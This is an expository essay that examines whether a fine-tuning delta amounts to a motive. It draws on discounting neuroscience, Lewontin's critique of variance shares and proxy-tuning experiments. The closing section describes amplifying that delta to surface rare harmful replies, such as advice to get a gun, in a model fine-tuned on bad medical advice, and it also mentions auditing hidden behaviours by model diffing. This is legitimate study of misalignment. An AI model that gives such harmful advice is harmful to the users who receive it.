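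Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968 to model how one generation plans transfers of wealth to later ones, but it is easy to imagine a character behind each parameter, one who cares only whether a reward is available now and another who weighs every day alike. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described self-control in similar terms, as a struggle between a "doer" and a "planner", as Wang and Monterosso (2025) recount in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*.

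A formula with a single parameter also produces the switch. *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging* (Moro, Saccenti and colleagues, 2023) calls hyperbolic discounting the most established model. In this model, a reward of x after t days is worth x/(1 + kt). With a steep k of 0.2, $11 tomorrow is worth $9.17, so the person takes $10 today. But $11 in 366 days is worth 14.8 cents and $10 in 365 days is worth 13.5 cents, so the person chooses to wait the extra day. The switch therefore doesn't show whether a person has one system for valuing rewards or two.

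### Two sets of brain regions

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for the two systems with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Their 14 participants chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The payments ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates ranged from the same day to six weeks later. The two options were always at least two weeks apart. Each participant received the money from one of their choices, picked at random.

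Some regions were more active when one option was money today than when the earliest money was two weeks or a month away. McClure and colleagues called these regions β areas. They included the ventral striatum, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex, which all respond to reward. Other regions were equally active whatever the delay. The researchers excluded the visual and motor areas from this second group, because those areas didn't respond more to difficult decisions than to easy ones. That left parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which they called δ areas.

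The activity also correlated with people's choices. When participants could have money today but chose to wait, the δ areas were more active than the β areas. When they took the earlier money, the two sets were about equally active, with a slight tendency towards the β areas. McClure and colleagues described a competition between an impetuous grasshopper and a provident ant, after Aesop's fable.

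A simpler explanation, however, is that the β areas track value at every delay. People value money more when they can have it at once, so these areas would also be more active when one option was immediate. McClure and colleagues estimated the value of each choice and removed its effect statistically, and the difference in activity remained. But they estimated value with a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week, which leaves out any extra value of immediacy. If someone values $20 in two weeks at only $12, the estimate would be about $17, and brain activity reflecting the $5 difference could be mistaken for a special response to immediate money.

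### One value for every delay

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this explanation in 2007 by comparing brain activity with the value that each participant's choices implied. If the β areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than those values did, because the choices would also reflect the patient system. Wang and Monterosso report that Kable and Glimcher did not find this faster fall. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked a single subjective value for both immediate and delayed rewards. Wang and Monterosso's laboratory ran the corresponding test on the δ areas and found no special sensitivity to delayed rewards.

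People's choices also fit the two-system account poorly. In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie gave ten people several hundred choices each. The choices departed significantly from what models of inner conflict predict, and they also departed from the standard economic model. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) proposed that people discount from the soonest reward on offer, not from the present. On that model, adding a year to both delays doesn't change the choice. Someone who takes $10 today over $11 tomorrow should also take $10 in a year over $11 in a year and a day, without the switch to the larger reward that β was meant to explain.

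Some evidence still supports a special response to immediate rewards. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), participants classified rewards without choosing between them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. That fits β better than a steady decline in value, but another possibility raised in the paper is that participants ignored the difference because they had no decision to make.

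### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

Brain scans can show that activity accompanies a choice, but to show that it contributes to the choice, researchers need to change the activity. One method, transcranial magnetic stimulation, sends magnetic pulses through the skull. A slow series of pulses makes the tissue underneath less excitable for a while.

In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (2010), Figner, Knoch and colleagues applied slow magnetic pulses to the lateral prefrontal cortex, one of the δ areas. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made people choose immediate rewards more often. People's choices between two delayed rewards, such as $20 in two weeks or $30 in four, didn't change, nor did their judgments of how much immediate and delayed rewards were worth.

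Suppose the formula's β is 0.8 and its δ is 0.95 per week. The table shows which option a person would choose, with the values of the $20 and the $30 in brackets.

| Parameters | $20 today or $30 in two weeks | $20 in two weeks or $30 in four |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, δ = 0.95 | $30 (20.0 and 21.7) | $30 (14.4 and 19.5) |
| β lowered to 0.7 | $20 (20.0 and 19.0) | $30 (12.6 and 17.1) |
| δ lowered to 0.8 | $20 (20.0 and 15.4) | $20 (10.2 and 9.8) |

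Lowering δ makes the person less patient in both choices, but lowering β affects only the choice that includes money today. So disrupting a supposed δ area changed behaviour as a lower β would. A lower β doesn't fully explain the result, though, because it should also have reduced the judged value of delayed rewards. Figner and colleagues interpret their result as evidence for a self-control mechanism, which could help people act on their valuations without changing them.

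The stimulation changed one kind of choice and left another alone, which is better evidence of separate processes than the fit of any formula. It also bears on one of the four conditions for two motives, that each can change independently. But the processes the experiment separated, valuing a reward and acting on that value, don't match the formula's two parts, which are a preference for immediate rewards and steady discounting.

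Later experiments complicated the result. In 2012, Essex and colleagues applied slow pulses to prefrontal and parietal sites. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* (2018), which McClure co-authored, tested the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Moro and colleagues list the effects on discounting (more discounting means less patience).

| Experiment | Left side | Right side |
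|---|---|---|
| Figner and colleagues | More (18 people) | No change (19) |
| Essex and colleagues | More (16) | Less (16) |
| *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* | More (15) | More (12) |

Results for the left prefrontal cortex are consistent, but studies of the right side have found every possible result, and the groups are small. The 2018 experiment also examined an effect that the formula leaves out. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, but the formula uses the same β and δ for any sum. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex reduced this extra patience for large sums, so at least part of what the region contributes depends on the amount at stake, and the formula has no parameter for that.

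Evidence about the β areas is even harder to reconcile with an impatient system. Moro and colleagues report that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex increases the preference for small, immediate rewards, whereas it should make people more patient if the region pulled them towards such rewards. They warn that injuries rarely have precise boundaries and that the brain reorganizes afterwards. *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over the orbitofrontal cortex reduces delay discounting* (2023) found that a weak electric current over the region made people more patient, though such currents also spread to neighbouring areas.

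*The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) combined brain stimulation with scanning and reported that this region also plays a crucial role in waiting for rewards. It seems to help people focus on their own future, and neither of the formula's parameters represents that focus.

### Where the dispute stands

Wang and Monterosso conclude that substantial evidence contradicts the account of competing β and δ systems. They emphasize how vividly people imagine the future and how they divide their attention between the amount of a reward and its delay. Reminding participants of their own plans, even a haircut, can reduce discounting, as can giving the date of a payment instead of the number of days until it. A person might therefore become more patient without a patient system overpowering an impatient one.

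*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024), which pools many imaging studies, found that impulsive choices and subjective value involve largely overlapping brain regions. It found no consistent set of regions for patient choices. These results fit better with a single valuation that other processes can influence than with two separate valuation systems. *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system* (2009) had suggested such an arrangement in a study of dieters. A value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health in dieters who controlled themselves, but only taste in those who didn't. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex became more active during self-control, apparently adjusting that signal. A result from Figner and colleagues complicates this account, because they disrupted a nearby region without changing people's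 judgments of value.

Researchers have not generally agreed on a replacement for the older account of β and δ systems. Marson and Cona (2026), in *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, describe three networks, for valuing outcomes, imagining the future and executive control. They say the role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is still debated, and when they electrically stimulated it in 33 people, they found no significant effect on discounting. *The effect of stress on delay discounting in female patients* (2025), a clinical paper, still presents the β and δ systems as a working model.

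Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is still a useful description of many choices, and the main dispute was about the two-system reading rather than the fit. That reading became less convincing when researchers compared brain activity with each person's own valuations, and the stimulation experiments then suggested a different division of functions. Even the evidence for more than one process doesn't support assigning one process to each parameter.

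### Genes and environments

To study a trait such as height, biologists split an individual's difference from the population average into a genetic part, an environmental part, an interaction and a remainder. They then ask what share of the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ, belongs to each. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin called this equation "completely tautological" because the interaction and the remainder are defined so that it always balances. Splitting a language model's output into a prior and a delta also balances by definition.

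Lewontin argued that the shares don't separate causes that interact. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

Suppose two types of plant grow to these heights in centimetres.

| | Cool | Warm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 14 | 16 | 15 |
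| Type B | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Average | 12 | 18 | 15 |

With equal numbers of plants in all four groups, the two types have the same average, so the genetic share of the variance is zero. The environment accounts for 69% and the interaction for 31%. If 90% of each type grows in cool conditions, the genetic share becomes 35%, and if all the plants do, it becomes 100%. The genes and each type's response to temperature are the same in all three cases.

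The shares also fail to predict the effect of an intervention. In the evenly divided population, the variance is 13 and the genetic share is zero. Replacing every type A plant with type B removes all genetic differences, yet the variance rises to 25 because type B is more sensitive to temperature. To predict this, a biologist needs the heights in the table, which come from growing both types in both environments. Lewontin called such a table of responses the norm of reaction and thought it should be the real object of study.

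The token-level delta similarly depends on the base model, because the same reward can produce a different delta when the base model would finish its replies differently.

Lewontin's argument remains influential. Northcott calls the essay seminal and extends its case against using variance shares to choose interventions. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, place it in Lewontin's wider campaign against biological determinism. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between effects on a trait and factors that biologists can measure. For instance, a type's average height doesn't identify the genes responsible.

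The difficulty is smaller when the effects of the causes add together. If type B were 4 cm shorter than type A in both environments, we could say the genetic difference was 4 cm without specifying where the plants grew. The share of the variance due to that difference would still depend on how much the temperature varied.

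## What does it show if the delta works on another model?

A delta is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model, so adding it to that base model always gives the fine-tuned model. It isn't guaranteed to do anything useful when added to a different model. Proxy-tuning tests this by taking the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of its base model, and adding it to the logits of a large base model at each token.

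The outcome depends on the large model as well as the delta. In the example of the dubious request, fine-tuning divided the probability of "Sure" by 3, multiplied that of "Sorry" by 7/3 and left "Well" unchanged. If a large base model gives "Sure" 0.3, "Sorry" 0.6 and "Well" 0.1, the same delta raises "Sorry" to 0.88. If another gives "Sure" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the delta only lowers "Sure" to 0.91.

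Let P and Q be the distributions of the large base model and its directly tuned version, and p and q those of the small pair. Apart from a constant in each context, the log-probabilities of the combination differ from those of the directly tuned model by

(log q − log p) − (log Q − log P).

The combination therefore reproduces direct tuning if and only if the small and large pairs have the same delta in every context. Only experiments can show how closely real models meet this condition.

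### Swapping sizes

In an early test in 2023, Mitchell and colleagues added a small pair's delta to a large base model, and a large pair's delta to a small one. They used three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, where the small models had 7 billion parameters (7B) and the largest had between 65 and 180 billion.

Each system answered 256 everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. The results were put on a scale where the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1. Enlarging only the base model mostly raised factuality, closing nearly 70% of the gap between the two tuned models on average. Enlarging only the source of the delta mostly raised helpfulness.

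This supports their view that knowledge comes mainly from the prior and helpful behaviour mainly from the delta. The larger base model also changed few words. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, most tokens stayed about as likely, and one of the few large shifts was in the calorie count. But the division was only a tendency, since a larger base model also brought some gains in helpfulness. Taking the delta from a larger source helped too, so the delta depended on the size of its source.

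The factuality scores come from GPT-4, whose accuracy as a judge was only lightly checked. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time about whether there was any error, and chance alone would give about 50%. Mitchell and colleagues re-examined 30 disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the annotators may have been less accurate than GPT-4.

### A 7B delta on a 70B model

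Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks. They added the delta between Llama 2 7B and its chat version to the 70B base model.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | Combination | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
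| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, the combination closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model. The 7B chat model alone closed about 76% by the same measure, so adding the 70B base model closed only about another 12%.

Every model had to answer without worked examples, and the base models often failed to address the question at all. Some of the rise in the arithmetic score from 9.6 to 32.0 therefore probably came from answering in the right form. The combination still scored far below the 51.8 of direct tuning.

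The result was weaker for code. A 70B model combined with a delta from a 7B model specialized in Python scored 70.7 on one set of programming problems. The small Python model scored 68.9 alone, and a directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2. On a second set, the combination scored 50.6, below the small model's 53.6.

The combination did better than direct tuning in one respect, giving truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model. Its answers were only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves.

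They also looked at which tokens the delta affected in the 13B model. In an equation such as "16 − 3 = 13", the model has to decide what to calculate on the left side, and the right side then has only one correct answer. On average, the delta raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left side and 0.056 on the right. This suggests that the delta contributed more to choosing how to solve the problem than to doing the arithmetic.

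### Deltas from reinforcement learning

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tested the more specific hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly makes a few reasoning habits, such as checking a result or backtracking, more likely, and that this change is similar in models of different sizes. They used Qwen2.5 models and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured the recovery rate, the share of the gap between a large base model and its directly trained version that the combination closes. The table averages six mathematics tests. The last column, calculated from the same scores, shows how much of the gap the small trained model closes alone.

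| Large base | Source of delta | Recovery rate | Small trained model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 85% | 65% |
| 32B | 7B | 63% | 30% |
| 32B | 1.5B | 27% | not reported |
| 14B | 7B | 84% | 69% |

The combination beat the small trained model in every case where we can compare them, so the large base model contributed something. The 27% includes a correction for one test, where the published recovery rate is 84.1% but the scores imply 32.5%.

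Deltas from larger models worked better on the 32B model, but the prompt in that experiment didn't match the one used to train the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model's delta might be weak because of its small size, the mismatched prompt, or both.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between deltas from models of different sizes. This measure treats each delta as an arrow in a space with one dimension per token. It is 1 if two arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Recovery was higher when the deltas were more similar, as we would expect if transfer depends on a shared change.

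But the cosine was computed from logit differences, which can make it misleading. The deltas (−1, +1, 0) and (+1, −1, 0) have opposite effects and a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to every entry of both deltas changes no probability, but it raises the cosine to 0.99. Subtracting each delta's average first would avoid this problem.

A good recovery rate also doesn't mean that the combination writes what the directly trained model would. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the untrained 32B model 50 solutions written by its trained version, its top choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time. Adding a transferred delta raised this to 96.4%, so the number of disagreements fell by only about a quarter.

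Their test on another family was less convincing. A delta from an 8B Llama 3.1 model raised the 70B base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.1 to 82.2. On the other five tests, the gains were between 1.2 and 6.9 points, and the combination solved at most 33.1% of the problems on any of them. There was no directly trained 70B model for comparison. The source model had also trained on problems from the same collections as the two tests with the largest gains, and Ouyang and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for those gains.

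### Other families and other tokenizers

Much of this research stays within one model family. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) takes the change that reinforcement learning made in a 4B Qwen3 model and uses it to train 8B, 14B and 30B Qwen3 models. *ProxyThinker* (2025) does something similar with models that reason about images. At the best strength setting, a 32B model with a 7B delta matched a directly trained one on two tests.

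Hayase and colleagues applied a delta across model families with different vocabularies by converting the models to predict bytes. They took the delta between OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version and added it to Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from another developer.

| Test | Llama 8B base | OLMo 1B tuned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
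| School arithmetic | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The combination only matched the small tuned model at following instructions, but it did much better than either model alone on arithmetic and general knowledge. Imitation of the small model can't explain that improvement. Hayase and colleagues didn't compare the combination with a directly tuned Llama, so we can't say how much of the possible gain it achieved.

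A delta can also be used to train another model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* rewards a student model according to the delta that reinforcement learning produced in a 1.5B model. One 7B student started at 56.7% on a mathematics competition, above the trained 1.5B model's 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%, but training it on the delta raised its score to 63.1%. The same delta raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a student from another model family, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

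Following the delta more closely didn't always help. In one comparison, a student trained on replies of up to 6,000 tokens moved further in the delta's direction than one trained on replies of up to 2,000 tokens, but scored lower (45.6% against 48.8%). A likely reason is that the small models' judgments become unreliable late in a long reply by a different model. The best KL penalty strength also varied between pairs of models.

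Transfer sometimes works no better than much simpler methods. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) tried proxy-tuning on difficult problems with a 1.7B model. Proxy-tuning corrected more failures than a plain retry on questions about what computer code does, but fewer on graduate-level science questions. The experiment was preliminary and used only one model size.

### A regularity beyond one pair

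In these experiments, a delta computed from one pair of models often improves another model, sometimes one with different training data and a different vocabulary. The identity log q = log p + delta doesn't imply this. The weather and poetry models also have a delta, but we have no reason to expect it to improve another model's arithmetic. So the deltas in these experiments capture a change that applies, to some extent, beyond the models they were computed from.

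Someone who defends the two-drive reading could go further and cite the OLMo and Llama experiment, where the large model, with the delta applied, solved problems that neither model could reliably solve alone. On this view, the delta supplied the aim of answering the question, and the large model pursued that aim with abilities the small one lacked. We expect a person's motives to work this way too, since someone who wants to repair a bicycle will use better tools if they have them.

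However, the result would look the same if the delta supplied only a habit, such as writing out the steps. That habit would let a model with better arithmetic reach more correct answers, even if neither the habit nor the arithmetic involved an aim.

### British spelling

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model on British newspapers. Before this training, the model gives "color" a probability of 0.8 and "colour" 0.2. Afterwards it gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the odds in favour of "colour" are 36 times higher. A larger base model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Adding the delta to the larger model also multiplies its odds in favour of "colour" by 36, which raises the probability of "colour" to 0.8.

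The transfer would probably work across many sizes and families, because most language models are trained on text in both British and American spelling. But it would be strange to conclude that the small model had a drive towards British spelling and that engineers had installed it in the large one. The spelling is a disposition that need not serve any desire, like the stutter in the philosophers' example. If an editor changed every "colour" back to "color", we wouldn't expect the model to look for another way to get the British spelling published.

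Real experiments include similar cases. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on arithmetic solutions that give the final answer after four hash marks. When they added its delta to 13B and 70B base models, more than 99.7% of the larger models' solutions used this format, although those models had not trained on the examples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fine-tuning a model on one author's titles, headlines or tweets would change its logits, then applies that change to the same model. This isn't transfer between models, but it shows that a useful delta can consist mostly of a writing style.

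A delta can also carry facts. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions, then used the delta to adjust GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the small trained model scored only 37.2% by itself. It would be more natural to describe this delta as knowledge of the news than as a motive.

### Shared training data

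Models in the same family are usually trained on much of the same text. If two base models were trained on the same question-and-answer pages, they will have learned similar patterns for what an answer looks like. A correction that makes one more likely to continue with an answer should often do the same to the other. The delta can then be quite simple, because the receiving model already contains most of what the behaviour requires.

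The OLMo and Llama result shows that a delta can transfer between models trained with different developers' recipes, but both developers use a great deal of public text. Two people who learned to drive in different countries can both follow the instruction "Turn left at the church" because they already know what a church is and how to turn. The instruction itself contains very little of what they do in response.

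If the two models were pretrained on overlapping data, the regularity would still be real, but it would be evidence of that overlap rather than of a motive that can be moved between models.

### The "larger model" delta

The combination can also be grouped as a small tuned model plus the difference between a large and a small base model. Its distance from direct tuning is the same under both groupings:

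(log q − log p) − (log Q − log P) = (log P − log p) − (log Q − log q).

On the left, we ask whether tuning makes the same difference to a small model and a large one, and on the right, whether size makes the same difference before and after tuning. The answers must agree. If milk adds 50 pence to the price of both a small and a large coffee, the price difference between the sizes must be the same with or without milk.

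So every success of proxy-tuning is equally a success for the delta between a large model and an untuned small one. If transfer showed that fine-tuning creates a drive to be helpful, it would also show that size creates a drive to be large. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) adds this large-minus-small delta while tuning the small model, and cautions that giving it too much weight can pass on the large model's noise.

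The delta between a large and a small model can even transfer to other model families. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) used the delta between the 35-billion-parameter and 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models to train three students, two of them from other developers. All three had already trained on text written by the larger Qwen3.5 model. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

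| Student | Before | Trained to match the 35B model | Trained on the size delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

The delta worked better than the larger model's probabilities, much as it did in the experiment with the 1.5B teacher. Gu and colleagues think this is because a teacher's probabilities include patterns common to its model family that have little to do with ability. On 70% of the pieces of text they compared, the 0.8B model would have pushed the student in the same direction as the 35B model. Adding this shared part back into the training signal made the Granite student steadily worse.

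Gu and colleagues also built a delta without a second model. The 35B model is a mixture of experts, so it contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. They ran it once normally and once with most of its usual experts switched off, then took the difference between the two outputs. Training on this delta raised the Granite student's score to 28.8.

Both versions in that experiment had the same parameters, so no training separates them. The delta still transferred to a model from another company. Transfer therefore can't be a sign that a delta came from fine-tuning, much less that it represents a motive that fine-tuning created.

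### Controls

Better controls could narrow down what transfers. Comparisons should always include the small tuned model on its own, since it accounts for so much of the 88% figure. They should also include the large base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. If the examples alone produce most of the gain, the delta may have done little more than show the model what kind of answer to write.

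Another control would separate the form of the training data from its content. Researchers could fine-tune a small model on the same arithmetic solutions, but shuffle them so that each question is paired with the solution to a different one. The model could learn to write steps and put the answer after four hash marks, but not how to solve the problem it is given. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the delta from correctly matched solutions raised the 70B base model's score from 9.6 to 53.9. If the delta from shuffled solutions raised it nearly as much, the original delta must have supplied mainly the form. In another version of this test, researchers could use Kocher and colleagues' token-ranking method to find the formatting tokens that rise most often, set their deltas to zero and measure how much of the gain remains.

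Three other deltas could serve as baselines. One would come from a small model fine-tuned on unrelated text, such as recipes, and another from a small model whose parameters were changed at random. Both models would have the same KL divergence from the base model as the real fine-tuned model. The third would be the real delta computed on one text and added to the logits for another. If any of these improved the scores almost as much as the real delta, the real delta's improvement would be weak evidence about what the model learned from fine-tuning.

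Researchers could test the effect of shared data by pretraining several base models on text that overlaps to different degrees, then exchanging deltas between them. If the deltas transferred steadily less well as the overlap shrank, that would suggest that much of the transfer came from shared pretraining text.

Even a delta that passed all these tests might carry only a skill or a habit. A test for a motive would need a goal that a model can reach in more than one way. For example, researchers could train one small model to persuade users with worrying symptoms to see a doctor, and another to include the sentence "Please see a doctor". They could then add each delta to the same large base model and test both combinations on a user with worrying symptoms who lives a day's drive from the nearest doctor. If only the first combination suggested a telephone consultation or a pharmacist, its delta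 would carry more than a phrase.

The result would be hard to interpret because the large base model was trained on text about many people who care about someone's health, and it could predict what such a person would say next. The researchers would also need to run it with a prompt instead of the delta, describing the speaker as determined to get the user medical help. If the prompt had the same effect, the delta might only have specified which character the large model should write.

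## What does it show if the delta can be turned up or down?

Engineers can also keep a delta on the model it came from and change its strength with the scaling factor, λ. Each token's new probability is then proportional to

p × (q/p)^λ = p^(1−λ) × q^λ,

and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. λ works like a dial, with the base model at 0, the fine-tuned model at 1 and an exaggerated version above 1. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two models, and negative values reverse the effect of fine-tuning.

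The rule that scales the delta by λ works on any two distributions. So if a model refuses more requests as λ rises and fewer as it falls, that alone doesn't show that the delta is a motive whose strength engineers have learned to control.

### A dial for any pair of models

The table shows the results of setting λ = 2 for the dubious request, using the three references from the earlier example: the pretrained checkpoint, the timid checkpoint that begins with "Sorry" 80% of the time, and a uniform distribution.

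| Next token | Fine-tuned model | λ = 2, pretrained reference | λ = 2, timid reference | λ = 2, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| "Sorry" | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| "Well" | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With the pretrained reference, the rule gives "Sure" a weight of 0.2²/0.6, or 0.067. The weights of "Sorry" and "Well" are 1.633 and 0.1, so the total is 1.8 and the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.04. With the timid checkpoint as the reference, the delta for "Sure" is positive, because that checkpoint gave the word a probability of only 0.1, and doubling the delta raises "Sure" to 0.36. Whether turning up the delta makes the same model more timid or bolder therefore depends on the reference.

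With a uniform reference, p is the same for every token, so only q^λ matters. Changing λ is then the same as changing the sampling temperature, a common setting that controls how predictable a model's output is. Software divides the logits by the temperature, so λ = 2 is a temperature of 0.5. This makes likely tokens likelier, whatever they are, and it would be odd to describe that as doubling a motive.

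The delta between the weather and poetry models can also be turned up or down. With the weather model as the reference, "weeping" has a probability of 0.13 at λ = 0.5, 0.70 at λ = 1 and 0.998 at λ = 2. As λ rises, the output moves smoothly from weather reports to poetry, then becomes more poetic than the poetry model's output, although neither model came from the other. Being able to turn the delta up or down is therefore no evidence of two drives.

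Turning the delta up or down doesn't require a second set of parameters. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reference is often the same model with a prompt that elicits undesired behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a reference with a safety prompt when the base model is unavailable. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that writes protein sequences, using a negative λ to steer it away from a version fine-tuned on toxic ones. Few people would conclude from this that either version had a motive concerning toxins.

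### Checking the dial against retrained models

The delta can always be turned up or down, but a given setting need not match anything outside the formula. One informative test is whether the settings predict what different training would have produced.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β gives each reply a probability q proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is the reply's probability under the reference model and r is its reward. Weakening the penalty to β/λ makes the probability proportional to p × exp(r/β)^λ instead. Since exp(r/β) equals q/p times a constant, this is proportional to p^(1−λ) × q^λ. In the earlier example with a reward for "Sorry", training with β = 1 gave that reply a probability of 0.54. Applying λ = 4 raises it to 0.96, the same as ideal retraining with β = 0.25.

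This result holds for whole replies and ideal training. In practice, training is imperfect, and software applies λ to one token at a time. Applying λ this way matters even when training is perfect. In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, the base model chose A or B equally often and reached a good ending 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. The table shows the probability of starting with A.

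| λ | Scaling the first token's delta | Ideal retraining with penalty β/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.90 |

Ideal retraining never raises the probability of A above 0.9, because a tenth of the base model's good endings come after B. Scaling the token's delta has no such limit, so the results of the two methods diverge as λ grows.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested how well the approximation works. They first trained T5-Large on examples to summarize Reddit posts, which gave them the reference model. They then trained it further with a reward model based on human preferences and a KL penalty of β = 0.1. They set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model with each penalty. Another language model, PaLM 2, compared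 pairs of summaries for 1,000 test posts.

The scaled and retrained models "generally agree well" in how often PaLM 2 picked their summaries as better, even when λ was above 1. Scaling also suggested that the original penalty was too strong, and retraining confirmed this. The test could have failed, because the definition of a delta doesn't guarantee that one training run can be used to predict the quality of another.

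Liu, Guo and colleagues also checked how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The scaled and retrained models agreed less on this measure than on win rate. Their results were close at low λ, but the gap widened as λ rose. So a similar win rate doesn't mean that two models assign the same probabilities or write the same summaries.

In a simpler experiment, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. Scaling the delta produced similar ranges of lengths to retraining the model, and with both methods the summaries got worse as more of them met the length target. Scaling therefore reproduced an unwanted effect of training as well as the intended one.

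In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models that generate images. They trained an image model with six penalty strengths and used scaled versions of some of the resulting models to imitate others. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error on an automatic measure of image quality was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. Moderate values above 1 still gave usable approximations, but higher ones produced visible flaws.

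These experiments show that the delta from one training run contains useful information about runs with other penalties. A single process can produce this regularity. In the earlier medical example, a positive test moved the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:1. A second positive result from an equally good, independent test would move them to 9:1, a probability of 90%. The second result doubles the amount added to the log-odds, just as λ = 2 doubles a delta. Doubling that amount gives the correct probability after the stronger evidence, even though the doctor has only one belief about the disease.

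### Exaggerating rare behaviour

Goodfire turned up the delta to look for harmful effects of training that are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Its formula starts from the fine-tuned model and adds α times the difference in logits, so α = 0.3 means λ = 1.3.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then asked it unrelated questions, including what to do about a husband the user was fed up with. A language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 mentioned earlier came from the mixture with 5% bad advice, at λ = 1.3. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

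A small change in the delta's strength can have a large effect because the changes in the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If it makes each token in a 60-token reply 1.1 times as likely, the whole reply becomes about 300 times as likely.

The judge sometimes counted fairly mild answers as harmful. One answer it counted suggested getting a gun, but another recommended building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The absolute rates therefore depend heavily on the judge. The increase with amplification is more reliable, because the same judge assessed both sets of answers.

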